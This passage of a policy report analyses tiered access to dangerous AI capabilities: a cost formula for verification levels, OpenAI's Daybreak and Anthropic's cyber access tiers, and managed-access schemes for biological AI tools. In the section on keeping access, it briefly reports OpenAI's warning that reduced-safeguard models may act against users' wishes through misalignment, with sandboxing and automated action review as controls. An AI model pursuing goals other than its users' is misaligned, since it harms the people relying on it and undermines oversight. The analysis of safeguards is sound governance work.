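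The developer scores the model's skill in each area of hacking from 0 (none) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state). The highest score determines the setting, as in Toh and Jain's scheme. The developer then considers which defenders to admit, based on how much others depend on them and how safely they could use the model. A company that makes a widely used operating system does well on both. People also depend heavily on hospitals, but a hospital often can't use the model as safely, because it has few security staff and an attacker might steal its login. The developer could instead give access to a security company that runs the model on the hospital's behalf.

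Differential access makes the harm of refusing access easier to see than a threshold does. While a developer withholds a model from a hospital, attackers may get similar help elsewhere. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. On those figures, a restriction that protects hospitals in January may mainly hold back their defenders by August, so a provider should review its verification levels several times a year.

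Both approaches still require deciding whom to trust. The Frontier Model Forum adds that small organizations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements.

### A formula for choosing the level

Once a provider knows which function it wants to protect, it can compare levels of verification by adding up the harm that each lets through and the cost that each imposes on honest users. It should choose the level with the lowest total:

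**M·q·H + N·(r·V + k)**

- M is the number of would-be misusers.
- q is the share of them that the check still admits.
- H is the expected harm from each one admitted.
- N is the number of legitimate users.
- r is the share of legitimate users lost, because they fail the check or give up.
- V is the value that each lost user would have gained.
- k is the burden on each legitimate user, such as time, fees and loss of privacy.

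The following numbers are invented. Suppose a function has 20 would-be misusers and 100,000 legitimate users, each of whom gains $500 from it.

| Level | q | r | k | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1 | 0 | $0 | 20H |
| Document check | 0.4 | 0.05 | $5 | 8H + $3 million |
| Full vetting | 0.1 | 0.4 | $100 | 2H + $30 million |

The document check costs $3 million in total, with $2.5 million from losing 5,000 honest users and $500,000 from the burden on all 100,000. It stops 12 of the 20 misusers, so it is worth using when H, the harm each misuser would do, is above $250,000. Below that, email is best. Vetting stops six more misusers but costs another $27 million, so it is worth using only when H is above $4.5 million. Between the two thresholds, the document check is best. If H is $1 million, the total cost, including harm from misuse, is $20 million for email, $11 million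 for the document check and $32 million for vetting.

Suppose the provider separates out the dangerous part of the function, and only 1,000 legitimate users need it, while all 20 misusers still do. The costs to honest users fall a hundredfold, and so do the thresholds. The document check becomes worthwhile at $2,500 of harm per misuser, and vetting at $45,000. This is the best argument for triggers that pick out a narrow function. A provider can be much stricter if it vets only people who want working exploits than if it vets everyone who uses a powerful model, including thousands of cooks and students.

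Making a check easier for honest people has a similar effect. If staff who could judge unusual cases cut the loss from vetting from 40 to 20 percent, vetting all 100,000 users would cost $20 million instead of $30 million. Vetting would then be worthwhile at about $2.8 million of harm per misuser instead of $4.5 million.

A forerunner of the formula is Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which compares the harm a restriction prevents with the legitimate value it destroys. It multiplies the ratio of the total harm of misuse to the total value of use by the ratio of the share of that harm the restriction prevents to the share of that value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys in value. In the example, the document check would pass this test at about $208,000 of harm per misuser. The formula's threshold is higher because it also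 counts the $5 burden on every honest user.

### What the formula assumes

H should include only the harm that access adds. If a gang can do the same damage with a freely available model, refusing it access prevents no harm, however severe the attack. H therefore falls as rival models catch up and rises when the provider's own model improves.

The formula also applies one average harm to all misusers, but the most dangerous are probably the best at passing checks. Suppose two of the 20 are professionals who would each do $10 million of harm, and 18 are amateurs who would each do $100,000. The average is $1.09 million, so the formula favours the document check. But if the 12 people it stops are all amateurs, it prevents only $1.2 million of harm at a cost of $3 million, and an email check would have been the better choice. The provider should therefore calculate the harm separately for each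 kind of misuser.

Another assumption is that a misuser who passes the check does as much harm as one who never faced it. If stronger proofing also makes people more hesitant, it could lower H as well as q. Conversely, V can be too low if it counts only the user's gain, because when a provider turns away the hospital's engineer, the patients whose records she protects also lose.

*Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (Khadka and Das, 2026) presents a similar calculation for banks, which have to decide at each sign-in whether to accept a user, reject them or ask for more proof. The model adds up the costs of admitting impostors, rejecting customers and running extra checks, and includes a separate cost for the personal data that a check exposes. In the simple case with no extra checks, the bank should accept a user if the odds that they are an impostor are lower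 than the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the cost of a wrong acceptance.

The same rule works for misuse. Of the 1,000 accounts that asked about the hospital's software, ten were malicious, or one for every 99 honest accounts. If refusing an honest user costs $500, the provider should answer everyone when each malicious user would do less than $49,500 of harm, and refuse everyone when each would do more. The provider could instead verify users' identities, but Khadka and Das would ask for more proof only if what the bank expects to learn is worth more than the trouble and the loss of privacy. By that test, an AI provider has no reason to ask for a passport if it will refuse the request whatever the passport shows.

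Khadka and Das also account for rare disasters, which an average can hide, by adding a charge based on the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose each of the 20 misusers has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. H is then $1 million, and the document check is the better choice under the original formula. But in the worst 1 percent of outcomes, the average harm is $800 million with the document check and $200 million with vetting. If the provider adds just 5 percent of those figures to the totals, the document check costs $51 million and vetting $42 million, so vetting becomes the better choice. Choosing how much weight to give the worst cases means judging how much risk society should accept, and the provider doesn't bear most of that risk.

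Finally, the formula treats q as fixed, but attackers learn. If a document check admits 40 percent of them in its first month and someone then starts selling a reliable way around it, that share could be much higher by the sixth month, while the burden on honest users stays the same. Khadka and Das propose that banks choose a policy that still performs tolerably under the worst conditions they consider plausible. An AI provider could repeat the calculation with a pessimistic value of q. If q for the document check rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the check would stop only four of the 20 misusers, and would be better than email only if each misuser would do more than $750,000 of harm.

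## Tiered access to cybersecurity capabilities

Providers have taken graded checks furthest in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme through which defenders can apply to have fewer requests refused. OpenAI's tiers mostly determine which models will help a user with risky work, while Anthropic's determine what kinds of work a user may do with much the same models.

### From invitations to applications

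OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Safeguards interrupted security work less often for individuals who passed an automated identity check, and a few organizations got more permissive models by invitation. In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to do more to prove that they were defenders. The highest tiers included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that was trained to refuse fewer requests and could look for flaws in compiled software without its source code. OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria" because it thought that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate.

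On April 7, Anthropic started Project Glasswing by letting companies it had chosen use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, to strengthen their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) puts the original group at about 50 and describes the June additions as including power, water and healthcare companies. Wider access would need stronger safeguards, which Anthropic said neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

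Other security professionals could apply to Anthropic's first Cyber Verification Program, which was free and eased the safeguards on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. The program had a single level of access, which did not include Mythos.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that access to models had become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI companies now helped decide who had it. That power is hard to contest when access is by invitation only, because a company left out can't tell what it would have to prove to get access. OpenAI opened tiers to applications in August, and Anthropic did so in October.

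### Daybreak, model by model

OpenAI's programme is now part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. It has two tiers above a standard account. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on an organization's systems and for advanced research into vulnerabilities. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI divided its models among the tiers as follows:

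| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
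| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing approved users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval for this model |

OpenAI's safeguard classifiers may block a request, or the model may decline it because of its training. Blue mainly relaxes the classifiers, whereas the Cyber models have also been trained to decline less often.

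OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which security researchers had complained about, completed 57.3 percent. Blue therefore does almost nothing for offensive work. It helps with defensive tasks that the classifiers were interrupting, which this test didn't measure. The test also counts only whether a model answers, so it can't show whether the tiers let in the right people.

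In the table, more capable models generally require higher access tiers. GPT-6 Sol refuses less at Blue, GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less only at Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires Red plus another approval. One odd result is that a Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol will get more refusals on their security work.

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, so for its general models, capability determines who gets fewer refusals rather than who gets access.

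OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, but ordinary users can't access it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. According to OpenAI results reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI first gave access to selected Red customers and plans to extend it to all of them.

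Capability doesn't explain every row. GPT-5.5-Cyber is older than GPT-6 Sol but still requires Red, presumably because OpenAI trained it to refuse less. The requirements also change over time. OpenAI says it is working to make reduced refusals on Astra available down at Blue, which would make sense if the added danger of a given model falls as rivals catch up.

### Who can join Daybreak

Individuals, organizations and governments can apply for Blue. Only businesses and other enterprises can apply for Red, although OpenAI has given some individuals access as an exception. The August announcement said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organizations, so the current rule is narrower or at least clearer. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to either tier.

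An individual must be at least 18, live in a supported region and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI won't start the identity check until the applicant has secured the account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona runs the check, which covers a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device.

An organization's administrator submits a form, and Persona then emails the named contact to verify the business. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that OpenAI then does its own checks of eligibility and suitability, and confirms which tier, models and users it has approved. The application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, asks whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. It also says that OpenAI doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

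OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but it doesn't say what evidence would be enough. A small firm can't tell from the help pages whether it qualifies for Red, so the pages fall short of the objective criteria that OpenAI promised in April.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic replaced its single-level programme with a tiered one in October 2026. Every tier covers the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but the safeguards vary by tier. The table gives the terms in force in early December.

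| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, and checking whether flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, imitating known attackers, and developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
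| Evidence | Verification of the person or business, and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Verification, authority to test critical systems, and an account of what Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit, though an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but high demand is causing delays | None |
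| US government role | None stated | None stated | Works with Anthropic on reviewing every organization |

These targets recently replaced a single target of seven business days for all applications, which appeared in an earlier October version of the page. Splitting the target lets Anthropic answer simple applications quickly. An organization that applies for a higher tier can use a lower tier it qualifies for while it waits.

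No tier permits:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request whose stated purpose is malicious

Some of these bans also restrict honest work. A bank might hire a firm to test whether the bank's website would withstand a denial-of-service attack, but the firm can't use Claude to carry out the attack, even with the bank's permission.

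Anthropic is much more explicit than OpenAI about the evidence it wants for offensive work. An established testing firm must provide one credential in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An in-house team must show that its organization takes security seriously, for example through an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

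Anthropic prefers sources it can check directly, such as a public register or an issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The list for testing firms doesn't include this requirement, although the tier covers only authorized testing. The omission is hard to explain, because an outside firm seems at least as likely as an in-house team to attack the wrong network.

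Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need help with defence, which the lowest tier covers. Project Glasswing's members move into this tier and don't need new approval for current models. Other applicants go through a review that involves the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

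Anthropic may also turn down an organization whose identity and skills are beyond doubt. It considers whether the laws where the organization operates could force it to hand over access, and whether someone could divert the capability to another use. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic could therefore reject a competent testing firm because of its location or clients.

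### Keeping access with the people who qualified

Accounts with fewer restrictions are more attractive to thieves, so both companies set rules for signing in. Individuals in Daybreak must turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords. It also blocks account recovery by email or text message, since an attacker may control the user's inbox or phone number.

Members must also register a physical security key. The key's secret never leaves the device, so a fake sign-in page can't capture it. OpenAI originally required keys starting September 1 but later gave existing members until October 1. During registration, OpenAI checks a signed statement from the key identifying the key's model, and rejects passkeys (sign-in secrets) saved on a phone or in a password manager.

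However, the user may keep a passkey that is copied between a laptop and a phone as a second way to sign in. Signing in with that passkey wouldn't meet AAL3, NIST's highest sign-in level. Membership requires a hardware key, but the key doesn't seem to protect every session.

Programs, unlike people, usually sign in with an API key, a long password that anyone who finds it can use. Anthropic's Defense Access currently requires organizations to replace these keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Starting December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends a system in which a program gets a temporary credential by proving where it is running.

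The rules for the higher tiers are less clear. Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team and Specialized Access to attest that they replace keys every seven days. But its setup instructions for the Claude Console, where developers manage their accounts, require those tiers to turn keys off. Customers who use the Console need to follow the stricter rule, because Anthropic won't activate a workspace that has keys turned on.

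OpenAI still allows API keys but restricts where they work. A key must belong to a named project that the organization has enabled for Daybreak. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests must by default also come from an approved IP address, so a stolen key would not work from the thief's own computer. Organizations with Red must also require staff to use single sign-on, so that the company's own login system controls access.

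Both companies limit approval to particular people or projects within an organization. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it, and users of its Codex coding tool then switch it on for each request that needs it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a similar process, in which an administrator creates a separate workspace and adds only the approved users. For Red Team and Specialized Access, these users must be members of the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the user limit, and if an organization exceeds it by even one person, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

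These limits are weakest on Anthropic's Team plan, where Defense Access automatically covers every member. If a company has 40 people on the plan and two work in security, the other 38 get the reduced safeguards too.

Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must link their cloud account. An administrator runs a command or creates a role that Anthropic specifies to show that the applicant controls the account. This stops an applicant from claiming another company's account.

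Members must let Anthropic retain data, which it uses to look for misuse. Organizations already exempt from retention for its most capable models may keep the exemption for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings, so for now only organizations exempt from data retention can use the programme there. OpenAI treats retention as a separate matter and lets approved customers keep an existing zero-retention arrangement. For GPT-6 Cyber, however, it generally requires customers with such an arrangement to set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

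Neither company lets members resell access or build it into a product without disclosing it. If a company wants to serve customers, OpenAI directs it to the Daybreak partner programme, where OpenAI helps it build and test the safeguards before launch. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product, and serving customers without that approval is grounds for removal. It accepts managed services, in which a firm's own staff use Claude and deliver finished work, and some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

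Approval can end for other reasons. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. In Daybreak, an individual who turns off the security setting or no longer has a qualifying key can lose access, and must repeat the identity check to apply again. Repeating the check is sensible because whoever turned off the setting may not be the person who passed it the first time. OpenAI has also removed some individuals because of a fault in its verification process.

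A verified user can also lose control of the model, which an identity check does nothing to prevent. In its August announcement, OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards could do harm not only through misuse but also through misalignment, meaning that they pursue something other than what the user wants. It advised customers to run security agents in isolated environments and to have an automated reviewer examine risky actions before the agents take them.

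### What the higher tiers add

The requirements serve four different purposes. Sorting them by purpose shows where each company becomes stricter.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Government ID for individuals; business verification for organizations | Photo ID and perhaps a selfie; legal name, address and registration number for organizations |
| Authentication | Hardware key for individuals; single sign-on for Red | Multi-factor sign-in for Defense; phishing-resistant sign-in for higher tiers, and for Defense from December 15 |
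| Organizational security | Named projects and user roles; approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Named workspaces; company devices, network controls, background checks and user limits above Defense |
| Proof of purpose | Description of the defensive work, which OpenAI assesses | Description of the work; professional evidence for Red Team; authority to test critical systems for Specialized |

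Identity proofing hardly changes as an organization moves to a higher tier. Anthropic lists the same photo ID and company details for all three tiers, and OpenAI's published steps include one business verification regardless of tier. Neither programme's help pages specify an identity assurance level (IAL). Higher tiers add requirements for how people sign in, how well the organization protects its access, and whether it does the work it describes.

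Stronger identity proofing would mainly stop impostors, so it is reasonable to also require evidence of professional work at this tier. Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access must show a record of professional testing, which takes much longer to fake than a document. That record only covers past work, though, and an accredited firm may later hire someone who sells what the model finds. Anthropic relies on background checks and user limits to address that risk.

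Anthropic can verify some of these controls directly, because the Console shows whether API keys are off and how many people have access. For background checks and company devices, Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have them, so a careless or dishonest firm could claim controls it lacks.

Anthropic lets users in its lowest tier use Mythos for a limited range of work, whereas OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users only on its less capable models. The need for stronger verification depends more on what the user asks for in Anthropic's tiers, and more on what the model can do in OpenAI's. Anthropic's design gives small defenders better help, but it relies on safeguards that can distinguish the permitted work from exploit development. If those safeguards fail, a lightly vetted user could develop exploits with the strongest model. A similar failure would do less harm under OpenAI's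 design because the model is weaker, but that design leaves individual defenders further behind attackers who have found a way around the safeguards.

### An independent researcher

Suppose a researcher working alone looks for flaws in open-source software that clinics use. She reports what she finds and sometimes earns a reward, called a bug bounty.

To join Daybreak, an individual applicant first needs a paid plan, Advanced Account Security and a hardware key. The applicant should use a personal account, because Advanced Account Security isn't available on an account linked to a domain that a university or employer has claimed. Then the applicant can submit ID. OpenAI doesn't publish a target time for its decision, and if the check fails, its support staff can't overrule the result or explain the reason for it.

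If she passes, she gets Blue. She can analyse malware or investigate a suspected flaw with GPT-6 Sol and meet fewer refusals, but GPT-6.2 Astra will treat her like any other user. She must also look after her keys. If she loses them, she can regain access with a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait. If she has lost that as well, she may never get the account back. Support staff can't restore her access, which also makes it hard for an attacker to take over her account by deceiving them.

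To apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, she needs a paid plan, a physical photo ID, a phone and a description of her work. She should hear back within two days, and if Anthropic refuses, she can try again after seven days with better evidence. Approval lets her use Mythos 5.2 to check whether a flaw is real, though on the cheapest plan she has to buy usage credits. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. The phishing-resistant sign-in required from December 15 may also apply to her, but Anthropic addresses its security requirements to organizations, so it isn't clear what she will have to show.

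Her bug bounty work counts as internal use, which Defense Access covers. If a clinic hires her to test its software, she needs approval for external use. The application for that approval asks for the name and title of a company officer, which is awkward because she has no company.

She can't apply for the offensive tier at either company. She could form a business, but Anthropic's route for small testing firms requires at least a year of registration and two testers with offensive security certificates. The business could apply sooner, and without a second tester, if it had one of the proofs that Anthropic accepts from established firms, such as a recent CVE credit in the company's name.

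### A penetration-testing firm

Suppose a hospital hires an eight-person firm to try to break into its patient-record system. Anthropic says that when an organization relies on outside testers, the testing firm should apply for Red Team Access, so the hospital can't get it on the firm's behalf.

The firm has no accreditation or CVE credit, but it can still qualify as a smaller firm by showing at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. It must also attest to its security controls, including company-controlled devices and background checks, which may be more work for eight people than collecting the documents. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that reviews are taking longer.

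Red Team Access covers only internal work, and nearly everything a testing firm does is for clients. To test the hospital, the firm needs a second approval, for a managed service. Getting it takes about another week, and the firm must explain how the service works, who operates the model and what customers receive.

To apply to OpenAI, a firm's administrator fills in the form and the firm passes business verification. OpenAI then decides whether the firm's work warrants Red. If it does, the firm sets up single sign-on and can use GPT-5.6 Cyber. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the firm needs separate approval and must provide a list of the internet addresses it will use.

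It is less clear whether the eight-person firm may then use Daybreak to work for the hospital. OpenAI's overview allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which the hospital has given. But the onboarding guide limits Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which is what the firm sells. Some security companies do have access to OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI's August announcement quotes the chief technology officer of one, SpecterOps, which was an early user of GPT-5.6-Cyber. The firm should still get written confirmation that client work is allowed, or apply to the partner programme, before it uses Daybreak on the hospital's systems.

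Under Anthropic's rules, the firm's staff can run the test with Claude, review the results and give the hospital a finished report. But the firm can't share its access with the hospital's engineer, even if she wants to ask Claude herself about the flaws it found.

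## Tiered access to biology capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both let independent security researchers apply for their lowest cyber tier. For advanced biology, they deal mainly with organizations, such as drug companies and university laboratories, so a biologist's access depends more on her employer than on proof of her identity.

### Why biology programmes rely on institutions

Biology programmes put more weight on what a provider learns before it grants access, because nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread from person to person. If the provider learns of misuse only after that, its records may help investigators find the culprit, but they won't stop the outbreak. By contrast, a hospital hit by ransomware can restore its records from a backup, and a software maker can fix a flaw once it knows about it.

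It is also harder to tell whether an answer is dangerous. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) points out that software can compare a newly designed protein with known harmful ones but can't reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do. A filter that relies on this comparison will miss a harmful design unlike any on its list.

Institutions already know much of what a provider wants to know. Universities and companies hire and train their scientists, and many have a biosafety committee that reviews experiments. A committee that has approved a project knows who is working on it, where, and for what purpose.

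Laboratories also matter because, according to Feldman and colleagues, most biological design tools have practical effects only after laboratory work, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. They want checks at both the software and laboratory stages, because if only laboratories checked people, someone could still use the software to build up dangerous knowledge, pass designs to others or have the DNA made abroad.

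The main precedent for tiered access to biology capabilities is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law lists the agents and bars some people from handling them. Each laboratory must register, appoint a responsible official and control access day to day. The government also runs a security risk assessment on individuals through the Department of Justice. The programme is therefore a better precedent for combining institutional and government checks than for relying on a university's assurance alone.

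### How NTI rates a tool's risk

Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, to make predictions or designs, and they are much more specialized than chatbots. University laboratories build many of these tools and usually release them free to everyone.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules for deciding who should get access to these tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organization, published it in January 2026. The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop, so its support comes from professional judgment rather than a trial.

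The developer starts by asking how far someone could misuse the tool. Carter and Butchello list potential misuses for eight kinds of tool, adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Three features can then raise the rating:

- The developer trained or tested the tool on new experimental data that isn't public.
- The tool can produce working designs unlike anything found in nature.
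- The tool works across many kinds of organism.

The result is a risk level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). A full assessment would also consider how likely an attacker is to succeed, which requires knowledge of past weapons programmes and of the attackers. Carter and Butchello accept that most developers don't have that expertise and offer the shorter method as a starting point.

A tool's rating can become outdated. One example given of a level 2 tool is a general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated by experiment. If a laboratory later showed that the model's designs work, the tool might belong at a higher level. By then, the developer might have given out copies that it can't get back.

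### How the type of access changes the check

A developer can let people download a model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights can run the model unobserved, retrain it, copy it and remove its safeguards. The developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and let users send requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then monitor the requests, ask users about unusual ones and close accounts.

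Carter and Butchello therefore ask for less proof from API users than from people who download the tools. Above level 1, using a tool through an API requires the same checks as downloading a tool one level lower.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Checks before downloading the full model | Checks before using it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
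| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiment | Contact details and affiliation | None |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that existing immunity won't block; unlikely to work for other viruses | Contact details, affiliation, firmer proof of identity, and a link to the scientific community | Contact details and affiliation |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | All the level 3 checks, plus documents for a specific project | Contact details, affiliation, firmer proof of identity, and a link to the scientific community |

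A scientist at a small gene-therapy company might want to use the level 3 tool in the table. If the developer offers an API, it confirms her email address or phone number and checks that she belongs to an organization with a legitimate interest in such tools. A company email address would help, and if the developer doesn't know the company, it can look at the company's website.

If the researcher wants to download the model, the developer also calls her by phone or video, or checks a government ID. It looks for evidence that she is a working scientist, such as publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. It also confirms that she has taken a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists. These checks would also be enough for API access to a level 4 tool. To download a level 4 tool, she would have to show something like a grant document, and the developer might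 contact a colleague who knows about the project.

None of these combinations requires a passport, because a call can replace an ID check. In NIST's terms, a user could get even the riskiest tool without identity proofing, since nobody has to validate a government identifier. The framework relies on evidence that would be hard for an outsider to assemble, such as a publication record, a funded project and a colleague who confirms it. But at level 3 through an API, most of the protection comes from an institutional email address, which a thief could take over and which a university may give to every first-year student.

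Companies that make DNA to order check customers more strictly than software providers do. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for documents about the institution and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello argue that lighter checks are justified for software because it supplies no physical material. They add that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

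Licences are supposed to stop approved users from passing a model on. At level 2, users may share it only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not share it at all. A licence can't physically prevent copying, so the framework also suggests letting users work with the weights on a protected system that blocks downloads.

### Who would run the checks, and whom they would exclude

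Some developers already separate API access from downloads, often partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through its servers, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. An API can also widen access, because users don't need their own powerful computers or the skill to install the model.

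The developer bears the cost of hosting the tool and checking applicants, which a university laboratory may struggle to cover after a grant ends or the student who built the tool leaves. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia argues that promotion committees have only recently learned to value openly released software, and that most would give little credit for a restricted release. A young scientist could therefore pay for the servers, answer the applications and end up with a weaker case for promotion.

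Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that would host many tools and check users consistently. Funders could pay for them, but whoever runs one has to be trusted abroad. Some foreign scientists might be unable to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee also said that some researchers fear that giving their names could expose them to intimidation or funding cuts.

Tests of legitimacy also favour people at rich, well-known institutions. A researcher at a new institute in the Global South may have no famous employer and few publications. The framework calls for flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to judge the evidence. Human review would help such a researcher, but it adds to the cost that small developers already find hard to meet.

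### The three layers of Know Your Scientist

Feldman and colleagues make the institution responsible for the first check. Their approach borrows from banks' customer due diligence. They call its three stages "tiers", but the stages are layers of defence that apply to every user.

The first layer is institutional vouching. A scientist applies through her university, company or hospital, which confirms her identity, her role and the purpose of her work. The organization hosting the AI tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts. It might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives government funding that comes with oversight, or has a good record. It would set stricter requirements for a tool that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. It would also turn away anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction for biological weapons offences.

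The second layer screens what the tool produces. Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and a person reviews the matches against the user's stated purpose. A scientist developing influenza vaccines would have good reason to produce something resembling a viral protein, so the reviewer would let her continue. The reviewer would investigate further if the same output came from someone who said he was studying mitochondria.

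The third layer looks for changes over weeks or months, such as repeated flagged outputs or work that drifts from the stated project. Signals accumulate until they reach a threshold, and a person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble could lose access for all its scientists. Hosts would also share a list of excluded users and institutions, so that someone removed by one host could not move to another. These rules would give universities a strong reason to vet people carefully, but would also make a wrongful exclusion much more damaging. Feldman and colleagues leave each host to design its own appeals process.

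Feldman and colleagues say hosts could adopt the scheme immediately, without new laws, because institutions already do most of the vetting. This seems optimistic, because biosafety committees review experiments, and someone would have to train them, or hire other staff, to judge requests for software. No regulator supervises how universities vet AI users, whereas FATF standards require a firm to be supervised before a bank relies on its checks. Feldman and colleagues suggest that US research funders could make such vetting a condition of grants, which would provide some of the missing supervision.

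### An independent scientist

A biologist might leave her university post and maintain free software that public-health laboratories use to compare virus genomes. She would have the skills and a good reason to use a restricted tool, but no employer to vouch for her.

Under *Know Your Scientist*, an institution can sponsor her. Her old department would submit the request, vet her and her project, and take responsibility for continuing oversight. If she misused the tool, the department's standing would suffer. The department gains little from sponsoring her, so a cautious administrator might refuse even after finding nothing wrong with her.

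Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. This is a poor inference unless the institution explains its decision. A department may refuse because it has no staff to supervise an outsider, and a host that treats the refusal as suspicious would penalize that person twice. They also argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that could help design a pandemic pathogen. That is plausible for the most dangerous tools but much less so for tools that interpret genomes.

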